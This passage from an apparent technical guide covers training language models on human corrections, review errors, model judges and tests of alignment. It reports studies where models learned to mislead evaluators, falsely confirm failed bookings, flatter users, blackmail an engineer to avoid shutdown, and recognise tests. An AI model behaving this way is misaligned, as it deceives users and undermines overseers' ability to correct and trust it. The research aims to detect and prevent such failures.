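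3. **Choose a batch large enough to test.** A product team has to test each version before release, so it can't retrain after every few corrections. To detect a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8% reliably, it would need to check about 3,200 answers from each version if the two versions answer different prompts. It makes sense to collect corrections until a change of that size is likely. Waiting too long has a cost as well, because the later corrections will still be about the old model's mistakes.

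4. **Mix in older data.** Otherwise the model may get worse at what it could already do, as happened with Yao and colleagues' clinical notes. Equal amounts of old and new data are a reasonable starting point. Retire old corrections once the current model writes better answers to the same prompts.

5. **Keep a held-out set.** Choose it by user, not by message, so that the model never trains on other messages from the people in the test. Shi and colleagues did this for *WildFeedback*. Also have people review some fresh drafts from every new version, chosen at random. Users' complaints can't replace this sample, because dissatisfied people are more likely to write back and nobody complains about an error they haven't noticed.

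6. **Release gradually and be ready to roll back.** Give the new version to a small share of users first, and decide in advance which results would stop the release, such as more factual errors or a higher edit cost on fresh drafts. Keep the previous model available. After a rollback, set aside the batch that caused the problem and find out what was wrong with it before training again. Label every correction with the version that wrote the draft, so that corrections of the withdrawn model's answers don't enter the next batch unnoticed.

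## Finding and limiting the errors that corrections teach

Developers can withdraw a faulty model only if they notice the fault. Faults that come from the corrections are easy to overlook, because reviewers who missed an error in the training data may also miss it in a test.

### Faults that reviewers miss

Suppose a draft says the Danube rises in Austria and flows into the Caspian Sea, and a reviewer changes "Austria" to "Germany" but overlooks "Caspian". SFT then raises the probability of every word in the corrected text, including "Caspian", as if the reviewer had checked it. DPO doesn't fix the error either, because the two versions differ only in the country. Another round of corrections won't help unless someone changes the sea.

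Kreutzer and colleagues found such faults in their translators' corrections and call this the "telephone game" effect. When one TED speaker mentioned a program called cadnano, the translation system changed the name to "Caboano", and the editor left it. Another speaker said "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", meaning the ocean as it is now. The system took "today" as the time of looking, and the editor built on that misreading by writing that the speaker studied the oceans daily. Both sentences read well in German. Mistakes like these tend to survive when something more obvious in the sentence needs fixing.

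One cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer one sees. *Post-editese* (2019) compared edited machine translations with translations people wrote from scratch, in five translation directions. The edited ones were simpler, more uniform and closer to the patterns of the source language. A model trained on such texts partly relearns traits of its own output, now labelled as human work, though these traits aren't exactly errors.

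Reviewers' expectations also seem to matter. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), one group of translators edited machine output and a second group reviewed the results. The researchers slipped some raw machine translations into the second group's work. The reviewers spent longer on these than on the edited versions but changed them very little, less than some texts that a translator had already edited. The raw translations may have been good, but people may also look for fewer faults when they expect finished work rather than a draft.

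Anchoring is easier to measure when people choose labels instead of editing text. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had 410 people label quotes from community discussions by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy. People who saw a model's suggested labels often adopted them and felt more confident, but they weren't faster. The themes are open to interpretation, so adopting a suggestion wasn't necessarily a mistake. However, the model appeared to perform significantly better when the researchers scored it against labels that people had chosen with its help. A developer who judges a model's drafts by how little reviewers change them may overrate the model for the same reason.

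People also miss things even when no suggestion anchors them. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) labelled over 10,000 short texts with attributes of the speaker. For example, "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests that the speaker is a vegetarian. The labels they applied were nearly always right, but for most labels they found only around half of the cases. The researchers measured this on texts with disputed labels, so annotators probably miss a smaller share in ordinary texts.

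Developers can estimate how many faults reviewers miss by planting known faults in some drafts, or by having two people review the same drafts independently. Suppose each reviewer finds 80 faults, and 64 are the same. Each then found 80% of what the other found, which suggests a total of $80 \times 80 / 64 = 100$ faults. Together they found 96, so both missed about four. The estimate is too low if the reviewers share a blind spot, such as the same wrong belief about where the Danube ends. Planted faults can reveal the blind spot, but only if whoever plants them knows the right answer.

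### When review makes the data worse

Reviewers also change text that was fine, as Kreutzer and colleagues' editors did. Most of these edits are harmless, but a few introduce an error.

Suppose reviewers fix 80% of faulty drafts and introduce a fault into 5% of sound ones. If a share $p$ of the drafts is faulty, then the share after review is

$$0.2\,p + 0.05\,(1 - p) = 0.05 + 0.15\,p$$

Review makes the data worse when this is larger than $p$, which happens when $p$ is below $0.05 / 0.85$, or about 5.9%.

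| Faulty drafts | Faulty after review | Share of edits that do harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 6% |
| 20% | 8.0% | 20% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 36% |
| 5.9% | 5.9% | 50% |
| 2% | 5.3% | 75% |

The last column leaves out edits that change neither the number of faults nor the meaning. This column matters most for DPO, which learns nothing from unchanged drafts. At a fault rate of 10%, review still improves the data overall, but more than a third of the preference pairs would have a faulty text marked as the better answer.

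The 5.9% is also the level at which the loop stops improving. If each new model reproduced the reviewed data exactly, a fault rate of 30% would fall to 9.5%, 6.4% and 6.0% in three rounds and then hardly change. A fault rate that started at 2% would rise towards 5.9%.

The best way to improve review depends on how good the drafts are. When 30% are faulty, fixing more faults helps most. Raising the share fixed from 80% to 90% cuts the faults left after review from 9.5% to 6.5%, while halving the harmful edits cuts them only to 7.8%. When drafts are good, reducing harmful edits helps more. Halving them lowers the break-even point to 3.0%, while fixing 90% of faults lowers it only to 5.3%. Developers should therefore put more effort into preventing unnecessary edits as models improve.

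One way to limit these errors is to require that a specific fault be identified before any change is made. *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) does this with a model as the editor. An evaluating model first lists the errors in a translation, and the editor is instructed to fix only those and to return the text unchanged if the list is empty. Human reviewers could follow the same rule.

Developers can also avoid sending reviewers drafts that are probably fine. In the earlier budget example, about 5.6% of the drafts that the selector did not choose were faulty. That is just below the break-even point, so having these reviewers edit those drafts would raise the rate to 5.8%. If people review a random sample of those drafts, a second person should confirm the edits before anyone trains a model on them.

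The calculation assumes that all faults are equally serious and that each draft has at most one. Reviewing clinical notes could be worthwhile even below 5.9% if it removes wrong doses and adds only clumsy sentences.

### What model-written critiques catch and invent

A model can help reviewers by pointing out likely faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. For most of the training data, contractors at OpenAI inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each bug as if they had found it in review, and then ranked several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew what the bugs were, they could tell which critiques correctly identified them. The researchers then used the rankings to train the critic with RLHF.

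For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote their own critiques, spending about 50 minutes on each. Other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, and over 80% of the time on inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and secondly because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

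The critic also found faults in ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". People who checked the answers it flagged confirmed a serious fault in 24% of them. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged and people who read a critique first may have been influenced by it. Even so, training on those answers as approved drafts would have taught the model many faults.

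CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques with more claims identified more real bugs but also included more false ones. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs.

Invented faults matter because a reviewer who believes one will damage a sound answer. Suppose a critic helps the reviewers in the worked example fix 95% of faults instead of 80%, but also doubles the share of sound drafts they damage to 10%. If 30% of the drafts are faulty, the share of faulty answers after review falls from 9.5% to 8.5%, but if only 10% are faulty, it rises from 6.5% to 9.5%. McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the improved reviews, so they couldn't measure the overall effect. They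 also warn that critics may introduce consistent biases.

Later work on translation found a smaller benefit. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed negations and altered numbers, in machine translations from English. In the main test, 24 professional translators edited the texts, and most of them saw possible errors highlighted. Those who saw highlights fixed 16 to 20% more of the planted errors than those who didn't. But highlights didn't make editing consistently faster, and most translators didn't find them useful. Several called them a distraction because they often marked correct text.

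The highlights also changed how much people edited. Translators into Italian who saw them edited more than twice as much as those who didn't, while translators into Dutch edited about a third less. With only three people per language for each type of highlight, the difference between the languages may come from the individual translators. But a developer can't assume that flagging errors affects only the flagged words.

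Having reviewers make their own judgement before they see a critic's can reduce anchoring. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own judgement, and then used them to find cases they had missed. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) instead shows people two conflicting outputs from different models, so there is no single suggestion to accept. For corrections, the reviewer could edit first, then see a critic's list of remaining problems and check each one against a source.

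### Answers that satisfy the reviewer

Faults that people miss become more dangerous when training rewards a model for answers in which people find nothing wrong. The clearest evidence comes from the three cases below, which used judgements and ratings rather than corrections.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied two tasks. In one, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, it wrote programs, and people had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF:

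| Task | Reward used in training | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Learned from judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Learned from general chatbot comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to write. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they weren't trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead,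 the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

How far this applies to corrections depends on how developers use them. It applies almost directly to reinforcement learning on edit cost, because people don't edit errors they don't notice, so training will favour convincing errors. SFT and DPO on a fixed set of corrections don't search for answers that people will leave unedited, so the pressure towards convincing errors is much weaker.

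But a correction loop that uses SFT or DPO can still leave a model whose remaining errors are mostly convincing ones. Suppose that out of 100 answers, ten have an obvious error that reviewers fix 95% of the time, and ten have a subtle one that they fix 20% of the time. If the next model reproduces the corrected answers, it makes 0.5 obvious errors and 8 subtle ones. Reviewers missed 43% of the first model's errors but will miss 76% of the second's, even though the second model makes fewer than half as many and hasn't learned to be more persuasive. Wen and colleagues' study found a different problem, since accuracy barely changed, but a drop in the amount of editing would hide both.

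Wen and colleagues leave open whether more detailed feedback would be harder to exploit. Corrections might be harder to exploit, because someone who will send an email or sign a clinical note has a reason to check it. A hired reviewer who is paid per draft has less reason to check.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a flight or other ticket, but its booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had worked, or to talk them out of the trip. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted that.

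Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded it. The simulated users' messages hinted at who was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the model learned to treat those users differently while giving the rest normal advice. Adding safety data to the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users were more extreme than most real ones, and Williams and colleagues describe one of their settings as unrealistic. The study therefore shows that training on ratings can produce this behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in products.

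One advantage of corrections over ratings is that developers can read them. If a user edits a reply so that it encourages their drinking, a filter or a person can reject the edited text, whereas a thumbs-up doesn't show why the user liked the reply. But the false booking confirmation would cause the same problem with corrections, because users can't correct an error they can't see. When a model acts through tools, developers should check its claims against the tools' records instead of relying on users.

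A milder version happened in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). It didn't publish a test isolating the effect of the ratings.

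OpenAI had only weak warning signs before it released the update. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it because the user data was positive. OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a release, even when user metrics look good.

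Corrections would probably have made this failure less likely in some uses and done little in others. People who need a usable cover letter tend to delete flattery that would embarrass them. But someone who asks whether to quit their job doesn't edit the reply, so the developer gets no correction of bad advice. Counting every unedited reply as approved would reward the same agreeable answers that a thumbs-up does. Even a text that a user sends unchanged may contain faults that the user didn't notice or care about.

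### Whose corrections the model learns from

The people who correct a model are rarely typical of its users. They noticed a fault, cared about it, had time and thought they knew better. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users want shorter answers and edit 60% of the answers they receive, while the other 950 are mostly content and edit 2%. If each user gets one answer, the first group makes 30 edits and the second makes 19, so 5% of the users supply 61% of the corrections.

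The training method can amplify this imbalance. Suppose the 30 edits shorten the answer, the other 19 lengthen it, and the reference model writes short and long answers equally often. SFT would at most reproduce the mixture, with 61% short answers. In RLHF and DPO, the ideal model's odds of a short answer are the odds among the preference pairs raised to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, they become $(30/19)^{10}$, or about 96 to 1. A preference held by one user in 20 would then make 99% of the answers short. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, but it moves in this direction.

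Reviewers also differ in how much they change. When Kreutzer and colleagues had several people correct the same sentences, agreement on the share of words that needed changing was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.82 when the same person corrected a sentence twice, so part of the disagreement between reviewers reflects stable personal standards. Sarti and colleagues found that whether a passage was left alone depended strongly on the translator. If strict editors supply most of the changes, the model will learn their standards rather than those of reviewers who were satisfied with the output.

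A shared model can't suit everyone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that a single default couldn't capture every preference among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at that time. Developers can at least find out whose preferences the model follows. They can compare users who edit with users who don't, by language, profession or type of request, and ask a random sample of users who made no edits to review a few answers. If one group is overrepresented, they can give its corrections less weight. In the example, dividing each edit's weight by its group's editing rate would restore the proportions to 50 and 950. But the second group's 19 edits would then carry nearly all the weight, so a few odd ones could decide the result, and asking more people is safer than relying on such large weights.

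Weighting suits questions of taste but not questions of fact. If users disagree about where the Danube ends, the developer should check a map rather than follow the majority. If two experts give different corrections for good reasons, as the professional writers did, it may be best to keep both as acceptable answers and not train the model to prefer either.

### Work that is too hard to judge

Some work is so difficult that even experts can't reliably tell which version is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

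The benchmark made from these scores contains 92 pairs of proposals, and the researchers estimate that an expert would match its labels 77% of the time. The best AI model matched them 60% of the time, and the others were close to chance. But the 77% applies only to pairs the team selected for clear preferences. Each label comes from one researcher who felt strongly confident after discussion and whose scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points out of five. Before discussion and selection, researchers agreed only 53% of the time.

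Nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research, so these figures measure agreement, not accuracy. If every pair had a right answer and researchers erred independently, 53% agreement would mean that each was right about 62% of the time. If they tended to make the same mistakes, each would be right less often than that.

Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards, slightly lower than before. Agreement rose only on judgements in which researchers felt strongly confident, from 59% to 68%, and these were a small part of the data. When Baig and colleagues sorted the disagreements by cause, the largest groups were different expectations about how well a technique would work (23%) and different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility (21%). In another 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, which is the only one of these three causes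 that more careful reading can fix.

More time per proposal might help somewhat. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each one, including discussion. The ten researchers also came from two organisations and sometimes judged topics outside their specialty, so others in the field might have made different choices.

The researchers compared proposals and didn't correct them. A correction can still repair parts of a proposal, such as a missing reference or a calculation error. But a reviewer who can't tell whether the basic idea is good will probably leave it alone, and training will treat it as approved. If the reviewer changes the idea, they may well make it worse. If reviewers fixed only 30% of the bad proposals and spoiled 20% of the good ones, then by the earlier calculation, review would improve the data only when more than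 40% of the proposals were bad to begin with.

Low agreement between independent reviewers is a warning sign that their corrections may be unreliable, provided that developers measure it before any discussion or filtering. The UK AI Security Institute describes scalable oversight as a general approach that reduces a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably. For example, a model can assist the reviewer, or two models can argue opposite sides for the reviewer to judge. An assisting model can point out a flaw in a proposal, but it can also anchor the reviewer on a bad objection. Neither method reveals how an experiment will turn out.

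Where possible, developers can wait for the result and train on that. Otherwise, they should let reviewers answer "I can't tell" and keep drafts that get this answer out of the training data, both as approved answers and in preference pairs.

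## Testing whether the model is better aligned

Once a correction loop is running, the first measure a developer sees is usually how much users edit the model's drafts, because users produce this data just by doing their work. A drop in editing after retraining isn't enough to show that the model has improved. Users may also edit less because they trust the model and check less, are tired, or have given up and accept drafts they don't like.

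### Why a falling edit cost isn't enough

Users repair a faulty draft only if they notice the fault and think it worth fixing. Leaving aside edits to sound drafts,

$$\text{share edited} = \text{share faulty} \times \text{share noticed} \times \text{share of noticed faults fixed}$$

Suppose users edit 14.4% of drafts at launch and 10.8% six months later. At least three explanations fit:

| | Faulty | Noticed | Fixed if noticed | Edited |
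|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 20% | 80% | 90% | 14.4% |
| The model makes fewer mistakes | 15% | 80% | 90% | 10.8% |
| Users check less, from trust or fatigue | 20% | 60% | 90% | 10.8% |
| Users have given up on fixing drafts | 20% | 80% | 67.5% | 10.8% |

The share would also fall if the users who edited most had stopped using the product.

A developer can rule out some of this by still sending a small random share of requests to the old model, without telling users which model wrote a draft. Suppose the edit cost was 0.20 at launch and is now 0.12 for the new model and 0.16 for the old one. The old model hasn't changed, so half of the fall comes from changes in the users or their requests. The other half comes from the new model, but its mistakes may just be harder to see. The developer can plant faults in drafts to check whether people miss more than before, although this is safer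 with hired reviewers than with doctors writing real notes.

Four further tests cover what the edit cost leaves open, and a sensible order runs from the quickest to the slowest:

1. People compare the new model's answers with the previous model's, without knowing which is which.
2. People who made none of the corrections count the errors in both.
3. Developers test behaviours that nobody corrected.
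4. Developers find out later how the answers worked out for the people who used them.

### Blind comparison with the previous model

In a blind comparison, both versions of the model answer the same new prompts, and a person sees the two answers in random order and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces two widely used forms of this test. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put their own questions to two anonymous models, vote for the answer they prefer and only then learn the models' names. It collected around 30,000 votes in its first month.

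These votes measure models by comparing their answers. Voters don't rewrite the answers, so a vote against the Danube draft doesn't record that it named the wrong sea. The votes are still enough to check whether one version of a model is better than another.

Human votes are slow and expensive, so Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a language model could cast them. On first-turn MT-Bench questions, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both figures exclude ties and cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers were swapped. With those included, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 66% of the time, and two human voters agreed 63% of the time. Random votes would agree 33% of the time.

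Agreement also rose with the difference between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Successive versions of one model are usually closely matched, so a developer who tests a round of corrections this way should expect agreement near 70%.

The model judges had several biases:

- **Position.** The researchers gave each judge two similar answers by GPT-3.5, then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30%. Claude-v1 was consistent in 24%.
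- **Length.** The researchers padded 23 answers by repeating a list in other words. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9% of the time.
- **Their own answers.** GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own 25% more. There were too few data to show that the judges really favoured themselves.
- **Wrong reasoning in front of them.** In 14 of 20 trials on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer, even to problems it could solve by itself. This fell to 3 of 20 when the researchers had it solve the problem separately first and then included that solution in the prompt.

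To deal with the first bias, evaluators can run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same. The last bias matters most for corrections of fact, and the remedy is to give the judge a trusted reference, as Sun and colleagues did with their reward model.

A new version can also win comparisons without knowing more. Zheng and colleagues trained copies of LLaMA-7B on conversations with ChatGPT and tested them on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 giving scores out of 10, and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions:

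| Training | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | 35.2% |
| 3,000 selected conversations | 5.95 | 37.3% |
| The full set, with 77 times as much text | 6.00 | 47.1% |

The small set produced almost all of the gain in the judge's scores but little of the gain in knowledge. Sets of human corrections are often about that size, so a higher win rate after a round of corrections may well reflect a change in style.

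### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose the new model wins 55% of 200 comparisons. The usual 95% interval for a win rate $\hat{p}$ over $n$ independent comparisons is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}\,(1 - \hat{p})}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.55$ and $n = 200$, the margin is 6.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 48% to 62%. This includes 50%, so the two versions could be equally good. With 1,000 comparisons, the same win rate gives an interval of about 52% to 58%, which excludes 50%.

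It is better to calculate the required number of comparisons before the test. If the true win rate is 55%, there is less than a one-in-three chance that 200 comparisons will give an interval that excludes 50%. To raise that chance to 80%, a developer needs about 780 comparisons, or about 4,900 if the true win rate is 52%.

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, which fails if several people judge the same prompt. Suppose the 200 comparisons come from 40 prompts with five judges each, and the correlation between comparisons on the same prompt is 0.3. The 200 comparisons then carry about as much information as 91 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 45% and 65%. Collecting the 200 comparisons on 200 different prompts would be better.

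Unreliable judges also make a real improvement look smaller. If people would prefer the new model in a share $w$ of pairs, and a judge picks the same answer as they would with probability $a$, the judge's win rate for the new model is

$$a\,w + (1 - a)(1 - w)$$

With $w = 0.6$ and $a = 0.7$, this is 54%. Distinguishing 54% from 50% takes about 1,200 comparisons, against about 190 for 60%. A model judge is cheap enough to run that many, but more comparisons average out only its random mistakes. If the judge prefers longer answers and the new model writes longer answers, more comparisons will make the developer more confident in a wrong result.

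### Model judges in 2026

Judges have improved a great deal since GPT-4, but developers still need people to find out how often a judge is wrong. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge still saves human labels after counting those needed to measure its mistakes. They had eight models judge each other's answers to exam questions as right or wrong, giving 56 model-judge pairs. The judge could save human labels in only six pairs on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and in none on MMMU-Pro, where the questions include images.

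The reason is that a judge can be right most of the time and still be poor at finding errors. If a judge accepts a share $s$ of the right answers and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, and accepts a share $q$ overall, the model's true accuracy is

$$\theta = \frac{q - \alpha}{s - \alpha}$$

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 95% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are correct 90.5% of the time, only 0.5 points better than a judge that accepted everything. If corrections raised the model's accuracy from 90% to 95%, the share of accepted answers would rise only from 90.5% to 92.8%.

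To use the formula, a developer has to estimate $s$ and $\alpha$ from answers that people have checked, and dividing by the small difference $s - \alpha$ magnifies any uncertainty in those estimates. In this example, measuring the model's accuracy to within 2 percentage points would take about 2,900 human labels with the judge, but only about 860 if people checked random answers without it. With a judge that accepted 98% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, about 300 labels would be enough. However, 58 of those would have to be for wrong answers, and if one answer in ten is wrong, people would have to check about 580 to find them.

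Choi and colleagues found real cases where using a model's verdicts would increase the number of human labels needed, and others where it could reduce it. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers were right 84% of the time, but using them would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5's verdicts on the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B were right 89% of the time and could have cut the number of labels by about a third. The calculation favours the judges because it assumes unlimited free verdicts and ignores the work of finding right and wrong examples.

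These were exam questions with one correct option. Model judges do worse where even experts often disagree, as with the research proposals in *TASTE*. For now, model judges are useful for quick checks during training and for choosing which answers people should read. The decision to release a new version should be based on people's judgments of a sample of its answers. The judge shouldn't be a model that helped write the rewrites or supplied the reward in training, since the new version has already learned to produce answers that model rates highly.

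### Counting errors with new reviewers

A win rate shows which model's answers people prefer, but not how many mistakes remain in them. To count the mistakes, developers need reviewers who mark each error in an answer. RLHF-V did this for descriptions of images. The reviewers should not include anyone whose corrections went into training, because the new model has learned what those people object to and what they let pass.

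New reviewers may share the earlier reviewers' false beliefs, so they should check facts against a source instead of relying on memory. They shouldn't know which version of the model wrote an answer. They should also count important omissions and record how serious each error is.

The test needs far fewer answers if both versions get the same prompts. The earlier estimate, which assumed different prompts for each version, was that detecting a fall in errors from 10% to 8% takes about 3,200 answers from each. With the same prompts, only those on which one version errs and the other doesn't affect the result. If the new version fixes an error on 4% of prompts and introduces one on 2%, about 1,200 prompts are enough. On average, that would give 48 fixed answers and 24 new errors, a net improvement of 2 points with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 3.4. The new errors are worth reading one by one, because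 they show what the corrections damaged.

Grouping a model's answers by stated confidence before sampling them for human labeling can make the estimate of its accuracy slightly more precise, even when the model is badly overconfident. Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.5 with 200 human labels. The typical error was 2.5 percentage points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, whereas a plain random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points. When they sampled the same number of answers from every group, the error was 4.6 points, because too many labels went to small groups.

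### Behaviours that nobody corrected

Counting errors on ordinary requests mostly tests the kinds of cases the corrections already covered. A developer also needs to know whether the model applies what it learned to similar cases and whether it got worse at anything unrelated. After the Danube correction, the developer can test similar cases by asking about the Volga, asking about the Danube in another language, and giving the model a longer task in which the river is a minor detail. The unrelated tests should include whether the model refuses dangerous requests, admits uncertainty, avoids sycophancy and uses tools honestly.

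Detecting rare failures requires large tests. If a model passes all of $n$ independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Three hundred clean trials are therefore consistent with a failure rate of 1%, which could mean thousands of failures a day in a popular product.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on what carries over. It addresses a failure of the Claude 4 models, which sometimes did something seriously wrong in fictional tests. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and it can use the affair for blackmail. The others offer a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing in 22% of trials on average.

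The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the model always behaved well. They then had the model answer such cases with extra instructions, for example to think about honesty and established rules, and removed the instructions before training on the answers. These answers were more likely to discuss the ethical reasons for the choice. In a third data set, which contained no temptations for the model, users described an ethical dilemma of their own and the model gave careful advice.

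| Training data | Size in tokens | Wrong action in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in cases like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, with more of the reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on cases similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. The model trained on advice did best in that audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on cases similar to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases similar to a test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

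The advice data also depended on corrections, but Claude made them rather than people. Claude drafted each answer, reread it alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave and why, and rewrote it to fit. Without the rewriting step, the rate of wrong actions after training was 19%, close to the 22% before training, so nearly all of the benefit came from correcting the drafts against the constitution.

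No person corrected answers in these experiments, so they apply to human corrections only by analogy. Still, a plain correction resembles the weakest data set in the table, since it shows what to write but not why. This gives developers a reason to collect a sentence of explanation with some corrections and test whether training on the explanations helps. They also have a reason to leave corrections of some kinds of error out of training. If a developer trains on corrections about geography and errors about history become rarer too, the model has probably learned something more general than the corrected facts.

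Other results are mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents used public tests for ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, to develop training methods. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had not trained for and in audits with longer conversations. The agents had to improve results on several tests at once, which may have ruled out fixes that worked on only one.

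OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that make the right choice in difficult situations. The model did better on multiple-choice questions about similar situations. But on more realistic tests with tools, its average score did not differ significantly from that of a model without this training, or even one trained on documents about AIs that behave badly. Anthropic had more success with documents about its constitution combined with stories of well-behaved AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The two companies used different documents, models and later training, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

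Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) still reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carries over and some doesn't. Developers should therefore assume that a correction has a narrow effect until a test shows otherwise.

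A model can also score well because it recognised the test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment, but had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Lindsey adds that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss the problem.

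Tests based on real use are harder for the model to recognise as tests and closer to the behaviour that matters. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had built tests from failures it had seen in long-running agents, and that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Held-out user corrections are a good source for such tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits in which investigators look for bad behaviour. Of these methods, only audits let investigators search for faults that nobody has thought to correct or write a test for.

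### Approval now and approval later

People usually judge an answer before they have used it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what people think of an answer afterwards. For two weeks, eight people used a browser extension that asked them to rate their conversations with chatbots on subjects such as travel, shopping and homework. When they later opened an email that seemed related to a conversation, the extension showed them the old answer and asked them to rate it again. They rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

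| | Ratings that changed | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 |
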